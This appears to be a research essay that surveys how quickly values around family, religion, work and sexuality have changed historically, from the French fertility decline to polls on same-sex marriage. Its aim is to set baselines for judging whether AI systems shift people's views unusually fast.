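Even a perfect fit to the settled model doesn't prove that people have fixed dispositions. In *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025), Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt illustrate why with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. Each draw makes that color more likely to be drawn again, so some urns end up giving mostly red and others mostly black, though all started out the same. The sequences of colors are statistically indistinguishable from those of urns that each had its own fixed share of red.

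They prove that no statistical test on panel data alone can distinguish the settled dispositions model from a model in which nobody has a fixed view. In this second model, each answer is based on the average of all the person's previous answers, plus a random influence that shrinks somewhat over time.

But the two versions predict different results when someone tries to change a person's views. If the person has a fixed disposition, they will return to it after a persuasive conversation. In the reinforcement version, the conversation becomes part of the history that later answers build on, so some of its effect remains, especially if it comes early in life. Experiments that change people's views and interview them again months later can help decide between the two versions, which observation alone can't do.

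### The main exception

Views of same-sex relationships changed in a different way from most others. Kranjac and Wagmiller found that between 1973 and 2018, the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with sex between two adults of the same sex rose by about 47 points. Within-cohort change contributed 27 points and replacement 17, with a small remainder that the straight-line model doesn't explain. Dividing their results for shorter periods by the number of years gives the following speeds:

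| Period | Within-cohort change (points per year) | Cohort replacement (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −0.26 | 0.27 |
| 1991–2002 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 2002–2018 | 1.31 | 0.51 |

Replacement sped up somewhat, but most of the acceleration came from people changing their minds. In the first row, the two effects nearly cancel out, because more accepting cohorts were replacing less accepting ones while people within each cohort were becoming less accepting. Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute the decline within cohorts to aging, though the method can't distinguish aging from a more hostile public mood. The figures for that period are also the least certain, because they imply almost no net change, while actual acceptance rose by 3.5 points.

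In *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006*, Baunach (2011) attributed about a third of the change in attitudes toward same-sex marriage to generational replacement, which leaves about two-thirds within cohorts. Rosenfeld's figures for 1988 and 2016 in *Moving a Mountain* also imply that support rose too quickly for replacement to be a plausible sole cause, at 1.7 percentage points a year. Replacement alone could have produced that rise only if everyone leaving the population had opposed same-sex marriage and everyone entering it had supported it.

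Panels give a more mixed picture. Kiley and Vaisey found updating on all six of their questions about gay rights. But Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage* reports on another American panel, first interviewed in 2006, in which the sociologists Michael Emerson and Laura Essenberg found no statistical change in people's views on the issue. They concluded that others had exaggerated the shift. A single panel can miss a change because of its timing or because the people whose views changed drop out, and this one has to be weighed against decades of national surveys. Still, it is a reason to treat the two-thirds figure as an estimate and not as a count of people who changed their minds.

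Some rapid changes in public opinion don't depend on people changing their minds. American views on legalizing marijuana also shifted considerably in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs that individuals had updated their views, and they attribute the change mainly to cohort replacement.

### Which part of the past to compare with AI

Because so much past value change came from new generations replacing old ones, the total trend is too lenient a standard for judging an AI system's influence on adults. A system that shifted adults' views on some question by half a point a year might only match the historical trend. But if replacement had produced nearly all of that trend, adults would be changing their minds many times faster than they did in the past.

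The pace of change within cohorts is the fairer comparison, but it varies greatly by subject. It was about 0.09 points a year in Downey's broad measure of conservatism, while views on same-sex relationships changed nearly seven times as fast, averaging about 0.6 points a year from 1973 to 2018. Almost any influence on adults would look normal if it were compared only with the change in views on same-sex relationships.

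This comparison doesn't cover children. If people form most of their values before adulthood, AI could have its largest effect on those who grow up with it, and that effect would show up in the national average only gradually, as they came of age and replaced older generations. To detect it sooner, researchers would need to compare young people who use AI heavily with similar ones who don't.

Lasting change is what to look for among adults. If many people over 30 changed their view of religion or marriage after using an AI system, and still held the new view a year or two later, that would be much more unusual than an equal shift in the national average.

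## How fast did family life and work change during industrialization?

The best-recorded change in family life before surveys is the fall in the number of children per couple. It is part of the *demographic transition*, in which a country goes from high death and birth rates to low ones. How much industrialization caused this fall is unclear. In much of Europe, births fell in the same decades that factories and railways spread, but they fell first in France, which was poorer and less urban than England.

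Births are only indirect evidence of values, so the most useful studies compare people from different cultures who lived in similar economic circumstances.

### Measuring the fall in births

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers at Princeton University gathered birth and census records from 775 regions in 25 European countries, covering 1831 to 1970. Their Princeton European Fertility Project remains the main source on the subject, according to Spolaore and Wacziarg (2021), in *Fertility and Modernity*. Its central measure is an index of marital fertility:

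index = *B* ÷ Σ(*M*ⱼ × *G*ⱼ)

Here *B* is the number of children born to married women, *M*ⱼ is the number of married women in age group *j*, and *G*ⱼ is the birth rate at that age among the Hutterites, a religious community that does not limit births. If a region's wives would have had 10,000 children at Hutterite rates but had 7,000, the index is 0.70. The index counts only married women and adjusts for their ages, so late marriage alone doesn't lower a region's score.

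The project counted a region's decline as starting when the index first fell 10 percent below its first recorded level, for example from 0.70 to 0.63. Across the 771 regions with usable dates, the decline started in 1899 on average, with a standard deviation of 25 years. France's early start widens that spread. Outside France, the Princeton researchers found that the decline began between 1890 and 1920 in more than half of the regions, although some were industrial and others still agricultural.

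Once the decline began, it was fairly quick. The average index fell from 0.59 in 1891–1920 to 0.42 in 1921–50, or about 11 percent per decade.

The 10 percent rule can make the change look more sudden than it was. The index falls by a tenth if every couple has slightly fewer children, or if a fifth of couples halve the size of their families and the rest change nothing. Critics of the project objected that a minority of couples may have been limiting births well before the official start date. They also noted that longer breastfeeding can reduce births even if no one has decided to have fewer children.

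### What can make couples have fewer children

Spolaore and Wacziarg describe the decision with a simple model. A couple chooses the number of children, *f*, that maximizes

*bf* − (*c*/2)*f*² − σ(*f*ₙ − *f*)

The benefit of each child is *b*, while *c* sets how steeply the costs rise as the family grows. Without any birth control, the couple would have *f*ₙ children. For each birth they avoid, they pay a price σ, which might be shame, a priest's disapproval or the trouble of finding out how. Their best choice is

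*f* = (*b* + σ)/*c*

With invented values of 3 for both *b* and σ and 1 for *c*, the couple has six children. If the stigma and the ignorance disappear, σ drops to zero and they have three. But families also shrink if *b* falls, perhaps because a new law sends children to school instead of to work. A historian who sees family size fall from six children to five can't tell from that alone whether *b* or σ fell by one.

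Even σ combines two things, knowledge of birth control and the belief that using it is wrong. Knowledge probably mattered less than belief in the early decline. Couples relied mainly on withdrawal, which people had known about since biblical times, and most of the decline in Europe came before modern contraceptives were widely available.

Economic circumstances affected birth rates, which tended to be lower in regions with more schooling, lower infant mortality and larger towns. But these circumstances explain less well why birth rates began falling decades earlier in some regions than in others that were just as rich and literate.

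### Why France began first

In *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, Blanc (2023) traced the French fertility decline using family trees posted on the genealogy site geni.com. France has no modern census from the eighteenth century, but amateur genealogists had searched parish registers for their ancestors and often their ancestors' siblings. From 31,553 people whose trees included these siblings, Blanc dated the start of the decline to about 1760. In less than forty years, the average fell to three and a half children per woman, while women in England were still having almost six.

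Family trees overrepresent people who left descendants, which could distort the results. But their trends closely matched those in censuses and other broad records where Blanc could compare them.

Blanc argues that this happened because the Catholic Church, which condemned withdrawal, was losing its hold on everyday life. The evidence includes wills from Provence, in southern France, that the historian Michel Vovelle studied. The share that used secular language in their opening lines rose from 13 percent in the 1690s to more than 80 percent on the eve of the Revolution of 1789. Requests for perpetual masses for the dead also declined.

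That is a rise of about 7 percentage points per decade, roughly two thirds of the pace at which Americans came to accept same-sex relationships between 1973 and 2018. The earlier change happened in a society without railways, broadcasting or mass schooling.

Wills are an imperfect measure of faith. Notaries often supplied the wording, so a change in the phrases they used could look like a change in their clients' beliefs. The historian Timothy Tackett has also argued that people may have turned against the clergy without abandoning Christianity. But people often made wills late in life, so young people's beliefs may have changed earlier than the figures suggest.

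Blanc compared French regions by the share of priests who refused the oath of loyalty that the revolutionary government demanded in 1791. Where many priests refused, the Church probably still had strong local support. Where the refusal rate was 10 percentage points higher, marital fertility fell below half the Hutterite level about ten years later. The gap between secular Provence and devout Brittany was as large as the gap between France and England.

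Priests took or refused the oath three decades after births began to fall, so the decline in births could have contributed to secularization. Couples who already practiced withdrawal may have turned away from a Church that called it a sin. But Blanc also found that before 1760, people from areas where priests later refused the oath did not have unusually large families, which suggests that a lasting regional difference doesn't explain the link. And among people born in the same district to parents from elsewhere, those whose parents came from areas with many refusals had more children, which suggests that couples carried the norm with them when they moved. These results make secularization a plausible cause of the decline, though they don't rule out influence in the other direction.

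Secularization also had about twice the usual effect in places one standard deviation more densely populated than average. In the model's terms, people in crowded places probably already had reasons to want fewer children, and a lower σ let them act on those reasons. They may have wanted smaller families before their beliefs about birth control changed.

The Revolution then changed circumstances directly by requiring parents to divide their property equally among all their children, including daughters. Gay, Gobbi and Goñi (2026), in *Revolutionary Transition*, compared regions that had different inheritance rules before the reform and found that the reform reduced completed family size by half a child. A key reason was that parents wanted to avoid splitting up their land. A farmer who stopped at two children to keep the farm whole may have valued large families as much as his father did.

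Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi (2025) argue in *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* that marriage and inheritance customs can also limit how much birth rates respond to economic development. Birth rates may therefore change at very different speeds in two countries that grow equally rich.

### How small families spread from France

Spolaore and Wacziarg found that the decline in fertility spread from France, and that it reached people whose languages were close to French before it reached others. If industrialization had caused the decline, we would expect it to have spread from England.

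The clearest comparison comes from the Belgian language border, where the demographer Ron Lesthaeghe matched 70 French-speaking villages with nearby Dutch-speaking villages in similar economic conditions. In 62 of the pairs, births fell first in the French-speaking village, and on average the decline began 20 years earlier there. There was a similar gap between larger places. In 1880, literacy was about the same in French-speaking Liège (59 percent) and Dutch-speaking Bruges (61 percent), but births began to fall in 1875 in Liège and in 1905 in Bruges.

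In Spain, Barcelona and Bilbao also had similar literacy, but Barcelona began in 1865 and Bilbao 60 years later. Catalan is related to French, unlike Basque.

To test the pattern across Europe, Spolaore and Wacziarg counted how many branches of the language family tree separate each region's traditional language from French, on a scale from 0 to 10. Italian scores 6. Comparing regions within the same country, they found that each additional branch delayed the decline by about 2.2 years. The estimate rose to 3.9 years in a smaller group of regions where they could also adjust for literacy, population density, urbanization and distance from coal. The difference between 0 and 10 therefore corresponds to a delay of roughly 22 to 39 years. Distance from English mattered much less, and its effect disappeared once they adjusted for the same factors.

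Their model of imitation suggests why distant regions could lag so far behind. A society at cultural distance *d* from the innovators takes 1/(1 − β*d*) steps to complete the change, where β is the strength of the barrier that distance creates. If β is 1, a society at distance 2/3 needs three steps, and one at distance 4/5 needs five.

Language is only a rough guide to culture. People in Quebec spoke French but kept having large families long after people in France had stopped. Britain had taken Quebec before the French Revolution, and the Catholic Church remained powerful there. A shared language may have made it easier for French ideas to reach Quebec, but it didn't guarantee that people would accept them.

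### The Bradlaugh–Besant trial

The birth rate in England and Wales began to fall sharply in 1877, in every region and in both town and country. *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition* (Beach and Hanlon, 2021) argues that a trial probably triggered the fall, because schooling and wages change too gradually to explain such a sudden break.

Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant, secular activists, republished an old American book on birth control, *The Fruits of Philosophy*, and told the police where and when they would sell it. They wanted to be arrested so they could challenge the censorship laws. About 20,000 people reportedly gathered for the first hearing. The jury found them guilty of publishing a book that would corrupt public morals, but a higher court overturned the verdict on a technicality the next year.

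Newspapers that had avoided the subject now reported the arguments at length. Beach and Hanlon found nearly 1,200 articles from 1877 that mention Bradlaugh or Besant. The papers covered the debate over whether a married couple had a moral right to choose the size of its family, but they didn't explain contraception.

Other things happened in Britain in the 1870s, so Beach and Hanlon looked at people of British origin abroad, who shared a culture with Britain but lived under different economic conditions. In Canada, they estimated births in 98 counties from children's ages in successive censuses. Before 1877, births followed similar trends in counties with more and fewer people of British origin. By 1878–80, births in a county entirely of British origin had fallen 12 to 13 percent relative to an entirely French one. Births in the average European region took about a decade to fall that far,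 even in the early twentieth century.

A comparison of individual women in the same county gave a smaller difference, about 4 percent. One possible reason is that French-speaking women had begun to copy their British neighbors, which would narrow the gap within counties. The individual data also missed children who lived with relatives or in institutions.

Births also fell among married daughters of British immigrants in the United States, relative to daughters of other European immigrants. In South Africa, they fell more in districts with stronger British ties, although that result depends partly on how much weight the larger districts receive.

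These comparisons point to a cultural cause, but not necessarily to the trial. To test the trial's effect more directly, Beach and Hanlon compared English and Welsh districts where a newspaper opened in the three years up to 1877 with districts where one opened in the three years after. The exact year of opening was largely due to chance, but only the earlier papers could cover the trial from the start. Each extra early newspaper meant about 2.7 fewer births a year per 1,000 women of childbearing age, a drop of around 2 percent. When they repeated the test around other years from 1872 to 1882, they found an effect only for 1877 and 1878.

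The 2 percent is the effect of one more local newspaper, not of the whole trial, since people everywhere could hear about it from other papers, pamphlets and neighbors. The method also can't show whether readers changed their moral views or went looking for practical advice. Annie Besant's own book, which did describe contraceptive methods, had sold 175,000 copies by 1891.

Generational replacement can't account for a change this quick. Women are of childbearing age for about 35 years, so fewer than a tenth of them would have been new to the group after three years. Most of the change must have come from adults who altered their plans. At most 30 to 40 percent of the trial's effect came through later marriage, so most of it came from married couples having fewer children, whether they married before or after the trial.

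Beach and Hanlon's best guess is that economic pressure for smaller families had built up for years while Victorian morality kept people from acting on it. The trial then made it possible to discuss the subject, and people learned that respectable neighbors were also considering having fewer children. If so, private views may have changed less in 1877 than behavior did.

This episode shows a problem with judging changes against an average historical pace. The European decline looks gradual over a century, but at least once during it, a large population changed its behavior within about three years. By a limit set at the average pace, the effect of the trial would have counted as abnormal, even though most people today would call the trial a public debate about a legitimate question.

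### Marriage and births outside it

Historians led by E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield reconstructed English marriages and births from parish registers, and civil registration provides figures from 1837 on. The table gives rounded values, with a recent period for comparison.

| England | Period | Change | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's average age at first marriage | First half of 18th century to first half of 19th | About 26 to about 23.5 | −0.25 years |
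| Births outside marriage | 1750–1850 | 3% to 7% | +0.4 points |
| Births outside marriage | 1850–1900 | 7% to 4% | −0.6 points |
| Births outside marriage (with Wales) | 1980–2000 | 12% to 40% | +14 points |

By these measures, family life changed slowly during the Industrial Revolution, and not always in the direction a modern reader might expect. Women married earlier, and the share of births outside marriage rose for a century, then fell under Victoria. In the late twentieth century, that share grew more than thirty times as fast as it had between 1750 and 1850.

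Both early trends could have happened without a change in values. A farmer's son might have to wait until he was thirty for the land or cottage he needed to marry, whereas a weaver or a miner could earn a full wage at twenty. Couples could therefore marry earlier while still believing, as their parents had, that a man should be able to support a household first.

Much the same applies to births outside marriage. In many villages, couples slept together once they were engaged, and neighbors made sure that a pregnancy led to a wedding. Once young men could leave for work in another town, fewer of those weddings took place. A rise in such births can therefore reflect weaker enforcement of an old rule instead of greater tolerance for breaking it. The later fall might reflect stricter morals or better knowledge of how to avoid pregnancy.

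### Clock time and the working year

Industrialization seems most likely to have changed people's values directly through work. The historian E. P. Thompson argued in *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (1967) that factories gave English workers a new sense of time. Before the factories, most people worked by the task. A weaver might do little on Monday, a day off so common that people called it Saint Monday, and then work late on Friday to finish a piece of cloth. Factories with steam engines and large workforces needed everyone to arrive at the same time. Employers enforced fixed hours with bells, fines and timekeepers, while schools and preachers taught that wasting time was wrong.

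According to Thompson, employers taught the first generation of factory workers that time mattered, the second generation campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. By then, workers had stopped resisting work by the clock and were bargaining over hours. If Thompson is right, a rule imposed by employers took roughly sixty to ninety years to become part of how people thought about work.

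His evidence came mostly from employers' rule books, sermons, diaries and complaints. These sources show what masters wanted, but not how much people actually worked. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth estimated that from court records, in which witnesses to a crime usually said what they had been doing at the time. If few witnesses said they were working on Mondays in the 1750s but many did in 1800, Monday had probably become an ordinary working day.

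Voth found that Saint Monday and many religious holidays faded away in the second half of the eighteenth century, though the length of the working day changed little. He estimates that the working year grew from roughly 2,600 hours around 1760 to 3,300 around 1800, or about 6 percent per decade, and then stayed near that level until 1830.

These estimates support Thompson's claim that the irregular working year gave way to a regular one, but most of the change came too early for factories to be the main cause. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771, and even in 1800 only a small minority of English workers had jobs in factories. Many of Voth's witnesses lived in London, which had few mills.

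It is still uncertain why people worked more. They may have given up free days to pay for tea, sugar, cotton clothes and other new goods, which would be a real change in preferences. Or they may have valued leisure as much as ever but worked longer because bread had become more expensive and they had more children to feed. Court records can't settle the question, because they show where witnesses were on a Monday morning but not whether they would have preferred to be at home.

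Working hours changed within about forty years, but the change in attitudes Thompson described probably took longer. Someone who measured only hours would have concluded that work values had changed when many workers were still decades away from accepting the new discipline.

### Railways, strangers and kin

Railways also changed daily life by connecting people to distant buyers and sellers. *Doux Commerce* (Posch and Raz) studies how this affected trust and family ties in the United States between 1850 and 1920.

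Companies may have built railways to towns that were already open to outsiders, so simply comparing places with and without a railway would be misleading. An earlier draft, *Markets Make Humans WEIRDer* (2024), uses changes outside a county to estimate the effect of markets separately from that of local railway building. A county's access to markets can improve because somebody builds a line hundreds of miles away or because a distant city grows, even if nobody lays any track locally.

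The researchers inferred trust and family ties indirectly from other records. According to Slashdot's summary, *Do Markets Make Us Moral?*, people in better-connected areas became more likely to marry outside their local community and to give their children names that were common nationwide. Local newspapers used more trusting language, but families did less to care for their vulnerable members.

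Posch and Raz report that migrants adapted quickly after moving to places with better market access, especially if they were exposed to commerce (abstract reprinted in Lewis 2025, *Crossing Culture*). They consider it unlikely that population diversity, economic development, access to information or legal institutions explain the results. They also found no systematic sign that better-connected counties had attracted people who already trusted strangers more.

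Trains made it easier to meet a spouse from the next county, so marriages between communities could increase without any change in whom people were willing to marry. Family care could decline because a daughter lived 200 miles away, even if she felt as much duty to her parents as before. A child's name is better evidence of preferences, because parents could choose a widely used name as easily as a local one. Parents who chose a widely used name may have wanted their child to fit in beyond the town, though they may also have been copying names they had seen in newspapers.

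*Understanding Cultural Change* (Fernández, 2025) argues that culture changes because incentives change, but that economists know too little about why the change is sometimes fast and sometimes slow. One reason may be that values on closely related questions don't move together. Fernández describes research by Edoardo Teso on the transatlantic slave trade, which took about two men for every woman from the African societies it hit hardest. Women there took over work that men had done, and centuries later, women from those ethnic groups are still more likely to have jobs, often higher-ranking ones. But the slave trade had no similar effect on views about whether a husband may beat his wife or whether women should have an equal right to hold political office.

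## How fast have religion, sexual norms and views of work changed since surveys began?

American pollsters began asking people directly what they thought in the 1930s, so we don't have to infer values since then from wills and birth registers. Views on different issues have changed at different speeds. Americans' views on legal abortion hardly moved in 44 years, while their support for same-sex marriage rose by nearly 48 percentage points in 28 years.

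### The usual pace

Rosenfeld measured how fast Americans' attitudes usually change, using the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2016. He took the 483 attitude questions asked at least three times over at least ten years, reduced the answers to yes or no, and fitted a straight line to each question's percentages. The pace of change is the steepness of that line in percentage points per year, regardless of whether the line rises or falls.

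The median question moved by 0.24 points a year. Three quarters moved by 0.50 or less, 95 percent by 0.97 or less, and one in a hundred by more than 1.53. The American National Election Studies, a separate survey of voting-age citizens, has a similar median of 0.27 but more fast-moving questions. Some of those probably moved fast because that survey changed its wording more often. Until 1984, for example, it asked about "the women's liberation movement", and from 1986 about "the women's movement".

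For the United States, we can call a change of up to half a point a year typical, half a point to 1.5 points fast, and anything above that a record.

These labels suit trends that last a decade or more, but opinion can move much faster over shorter periods. Between 1964 and 1972, the share of Americans who thought the country should have stayed out of Vietnam rose from 22.5 to 56.9 percent, or 4.3 points a year. In 1963, the share who named civil rights or race as the country's most important problem jumped from about 5 to 50 percent, and by 1965 it was back below 20. Opinion on Vietnam shifted as the war itself changed, and the swing in concern about civil rights reflected changes in the news rather than in people's values.

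### Religion

Religious trends changed direction during the survey era. Inglehart's *Why is religion suddenly declining?* examined 49 countries with 60 percent of the world's population. From 1981 to 2007, people became more religious in 33 of them, including most of the former communist and developing countries. Most rich countries became less religious. Weekly attendance at services fell strongly in Spain, the Netherlands and Germany, for example, according to BBVA OpenMind, which drew on the same surveys.

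Then the main trend reversed. From about 2007 to 2019, 43 of the 49 countries became less religious, according to a passage from Inglehart's article quoted by (Roughly) Daily. The World Values Survey's *Giving Up on God* (2021) later announced an amendment to the article, so "most countries" is a safer claim than the exact number.

Percentages show the pace of change better than a count of countries, which treats a slight decline the same as a steep one. In 2015, 66 percent of American adults said religion was an important part of their daily life. According to Gallup's *Drop in U.S. Religiosity Among Largest in World*, 49 percent did in 2025, an average fall of 1.7 points a year. Only 14 of the more than 160 countries Gallup has surveyed since 2007 have had a drop of more than 15 points in any ten-year period.

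Generational replacement can't explain all of this change. If the Americans who came of age in those ten years were 40 points less likely to call religion important than the Americans who died, replacement would explain only about 7 of the 17 points by the one-in-sixty rule.

Older American figures show much slower change. In the General Social Survey, weekly attendance fell from about 36 or 37 percent in the early 1970s to 30 or 31 percent in 2006, less than 0.2 points a year. The share who never attended rose from 9 to 22.5 percent, or 0.4 points a year. The share with no religion stayed between 5 and 7 percent until 1991, then rose to 16 percent by 2006, or about 0.7 points a year. Tracking only the share with no religion would therefore have shown little change for almost two decades, even though more people were staying away from services.

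That order of events may be common. *The Three Stages of Religious Decline Around the World* (Stolz et al., 2025) proposes that religion fades between generations in a fixed sequence. People first attend services less, then find religion less important, and finally stop identifying with one. Pew Research Center (2025), whose surveys in 111 countries and territories supplied the data, describes this as a slow process that happens as younger generations replace older ones. The pattern appears on every populated continent, including in countries where most people are Muslim, Buddhist or Hindu.

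The main evidence compares younger and older adults in recent surveys, which can't separate the effects of generation and age, so the researchers also used older surveys. Nuffield College's *New study reveals religion declines across generations in three steps* reports that they checked the results against World Values Survey and European Values Study data from 58 countries, and analyzed 17 countries with at least five survey waves. This makes a generational explanation more plausible, but those 17 countries have the longest survey records and may not be typical.

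There are exceptions. In Israel, younger adults are about as religious as their elders, partly because so many have Orthodox or ultra-Orthodox parents (Hackett 2025). In much of post-communist Eastern Europe, religious revivals linked to nationalism seem to have hidden the longer trend. These revivals probably also help explain why Inglehart found so many countries becoming more religious before 2007.

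The world could become more religious on average even as most countries become less so. According to University of Oxford's *Global study uncovers common three-stage sequence in religious decline*, the most religious countries tend to be poorer and have more children, so their share of the world's population is growing.

### Sex, marriage and divorce

The longest record in this area concerns behavior. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (2014), by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Jeremy Greenwood and Nezih Guner, puts the share of American women who had sex before marriage by age 19 at 6 percent in 1900 and about 75 percent a century later, an average rise of 0.7 percentage points a year. The paper attributes the rise mainly to better contraception, which made sex before marriage less risky and gave parents and churches less reason to condemn it. So part of the rise may reflect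 better protection rather than a change in what women wanted.

Attitudes toward divorce and sex outside marriage have changed at a similar speed. In 2001, 59 percent of Americans considered divorce morally acceptable and 53 percent said the same of sex between an unmarried man and woman, according to Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans’ views on moral issues*. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* puts the figures at 74 and 65 percent in May 2026. Acceptance therefore rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a year for divorce and about 0.5 for unmarried sex.

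Americans did not relax every sexual norm. In Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, 7 percent of adults accepted extramarital affairs in 2001 and 8 percent did in 2025. People seem to have become more willing to let unmarried adults make their own choices, but not more accepting of infidelity.

Much of the rise in acceptance has stopped in recent years, and some of it has reversed. In Gallup's polls, the share who found it acceptable to have a baby outside marriage fell from 67 percent in 2025 to 58 percent in 2026. But a single year's change is a poor basis for estimating pace, because Gallup asked only about 750 people about each item. The margin of error for the difference between two such polls is about 7 points, so the true drop could be as small as 2. Results for smaller groups are even less steady. Over the same year, acceptance of divorce rose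 12 points among Republicans and fell 14 among independents, while the national figure went from 75 to 74 percent.

*Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel, 2015) combines World Values Survey answers on divorce, abortion and homosexuality into an index of acceptance from 0 to 1. In eleven rich countries surveyed at both ends of the period 1981 to 2008, the average rose by 0.20, which is about 1.8 steps on the survey's ten-point scale, or one step every 15 years. Support for gender equality rose by only 0.10 over the same period. In a wider group of fifty countries, the acceptance index rose by 0.10 over an average of 17 years. It rose noticeably in 37 of them and fell noticeably in 5.

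Alexander and her colleagues argue that people value freedom of choice more when they have more use for it. Someone who expects to live to 80, has been to school and will raise two children has more choices to make than someone who expects to bury several of her children. They add that valuing freedom of choice more loosens sexual norms only where religion also weakens. In the United States, acceptance of same-sex relationships first rose and then fell during a recent decade in which religiosity fell 17 points, which fits their claim only if weaker religion is necessary but not sufficient for looser norms.

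### Same-sex marriage, the record case

The share of Americans who agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6 percent in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016, the largest change among the 483 questions Rosenfeld studied. By his fitted line, support rose 1.76 points a year, about seven times the median rate for those questions.

For contrast, Rosenfeld chose a question about whether a woman too poor to afford more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Support fell from 48.9 percent in 1972 to 43.9 percent in 2016, or about 0.1 points a year. Abortion and same-sex marriage both involve sex, family and church teaching, and both have divided the political parties. If Americans had simply become more liberal about everything, support for both should have risen.

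Same-sex marriage is safest to describe as one of a handful of extreme cases, because whether it holds the record for fastest change depends somewhat on the measure. Some attitudes to racial segregation changed faster in the 1960s and 1970s, though for fewer years. Support for legal marijuana, counted from 1988, rose as fast in log-odds (0.068 a year, against 0.066 for same-sex marriage). Rosenfeld counted people who neither agreed nor disagreed as not approving. If he had left them out, questions about interracial marriage would have shown a larger total change.

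Rosenfeld looked for causes specific to gay rights, beginning with the timing of the shift toward acceptance. The share of Americans who said that sex between two people of the same sex was "always wrong" fell from 77.4 percent in 1991 to 66.1 percent in 1993.

The turn coincided with Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign. Clinton promised to let gay people serve in the military and included them in his speech accepting the Democratic nomination. Before that, national leaders had mostly been hostile when they mentioned gay people at all, and many voters knew no openly gay person who could have given them a different impression. Rosenfeld calls the timing only suggestive. Clinton later signed laws that restricted gay rights, but public opinion kept moving in favor of them.

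Rosenfeld's other explanation is personal contact. The share of Americans who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6 percent in 1985 to 67.0 percent in 2008, largely because more gay people came out. In *Newsweek* polls, people with such a friend were more likely to support same-sex marriage, even after Rosenfeld adjusted for age, party, region, education and other traits. His estimate can be written as

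odds with a gay friend = *e*^0.74 × odds without one

Someone with a 35 percent chance of supporting same-sex marriage would have a 53 percent chance after adding such a friend, because their odds would rise by a factor of about 2.1 (*e*^0.74).

Gay people may have come out mainly to friends they expected to be supportive, which would make contact look more persuasive than it was. Rosenfeld's adjustments reduce this problem but can't remove it. Even taken at face value, the estimate explains only about a sixth of the increase in national support. If 44 percent of the population gained a gay friend and each became 18 points more likely to approve, support would rise by about 8 points.

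Contact may also have had indirect effects. After a court legalized same-sex marriage in Massachusetts, campaigners introduced state legislators to married gay couples from their districts. Some of the legislators had never knowingly spoken to a gay person. The governor and the Catholic Church wanted to overturn the ruling, but the legislature blocked the attempt.

Money doesn't explain the shift in public opinion toward gay rights. In the early 1990s, the main national groups opposed to gay rights had more than ten times the revenue of the main groups in favor. Even in 2010, the groups in favor took in barely a third as much as those opposed.

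A separate series from Gallup (2026) continues to the present. Gallup asks a different question, whether the law should recognize same-sex marriages as valid, so its percentages shouldn't be joined to Rosenfeld's.

| Period | Support | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2009 | 27% to 40% | 1.0 |
| 2009–2015 | 40% to 60% | 3.3 |
| 2015–2022 | 60% to 71% | 1.6 |
| 2023–2026 | 71% to 65% | −2.0 |

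The pace of change also tripled after 2009 when measured in log-odds, from about 0.045 to 0.135 a year, so the acceleration is not just a product of the unit. But starting from 2009 exaggerates it, because support had been 46 percent in 2007. From 2007 to 2015, support rose about 1.8 points a year. Readings taken close together can differ for reasons that have little to do with values. Gallup measured support at 28 percent in March 2005 and at 39 percent about six weeks later.

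In *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*, Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) attribute most of the recent fall in support to Republicans, while the views of Democrats and independents stayed largely stable. Gallup reported Republican support at 55 percent in 2021 and 2022. By 2026 it had fallen to 37 percent, a loss of 4.5 points a year since 2022, which is faster than national support ever rose over a similar period. National acceptance of gay and lesbian relationships also rose and then fell, from 40 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2022 and 62 percent in 2026.

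Part of the Republican drop could come from supporters of same-sex marriage leaving the party, and part could be sampling error, since each poll includes only a few hundred Republicans. But four years is too short for generational replacement to matter much, so many people probably changed their minds.

Support peaked in 2022 and 2023, and ChatGPT came out between those two polls. Chatbots are unlikely to have caused the decline that followed, since Democrats could use them too and their support hardly changed. Without the figures by party, though, the national trend might have been mistaken for evidence of AI's influence.

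### Why a slow change can speed up

*Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* (Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart, 2017) explains such accelerations. When many infants died, societies needed many births and enforced norms against divorce, abortion, homosexuality and women's independence. As life became more secure, people who grew up in safety no longer saw a need for those norms. For decades, though, average values changed only as fast as generations replaced one another.

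During that time, conformity slowed the change further, because people who accepted homosexuality had reason to keep quiet about it. Once most people accepted it, those who wanted to fit in had a reason to stop condemning it, and older people began to change along with the young.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that generational replacement adds 0.6 points of approval a year, and that conformity adds 0.02 points a year for each point approval is above 50 percent and subtracts 0.02 for each point it is below. Approval then rises by 0.2 points a year (0.6 − 0.4) when it is at 30 percent, and by 1.0 point a year (0.6 + 0.4) when it is at 70 percent. The second pace is five times the first, although generations replace one another at the same rate.

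The Gallup series partly fits this account, because support first passed 50 percent in 2011, in the middle of its fastest rise. The beginning and the end fit less well. Hostility started to fall in 1991, when more than three quarters of Americans still condemned gay sex, so conformity should have kept the old norm in place. Something else must have started the change, perhaps Clinton's campaign or the number of people coming out. Conformity also can't easily explain why support fell after reaching 71 percent.

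People may conform to their own group rather than to the whole nation. Same-sex marriage had majority support among Republicans for only about two years. If Republicans mostly care what other Republicans think, the pressure on them may have turned against same-sex marriage again.

### Women's work and the importance of work

Pollsters have long asked Americans whether they approve of a married woman earning money if her husband can support her. About a fifth approved in the late 1930s, and about four fifths did in the late 1990s. Approval rose by roughly 1 percentage point a year, more slowly than support for same-sex marriage, but the rise lasted sixty years, twice as long.

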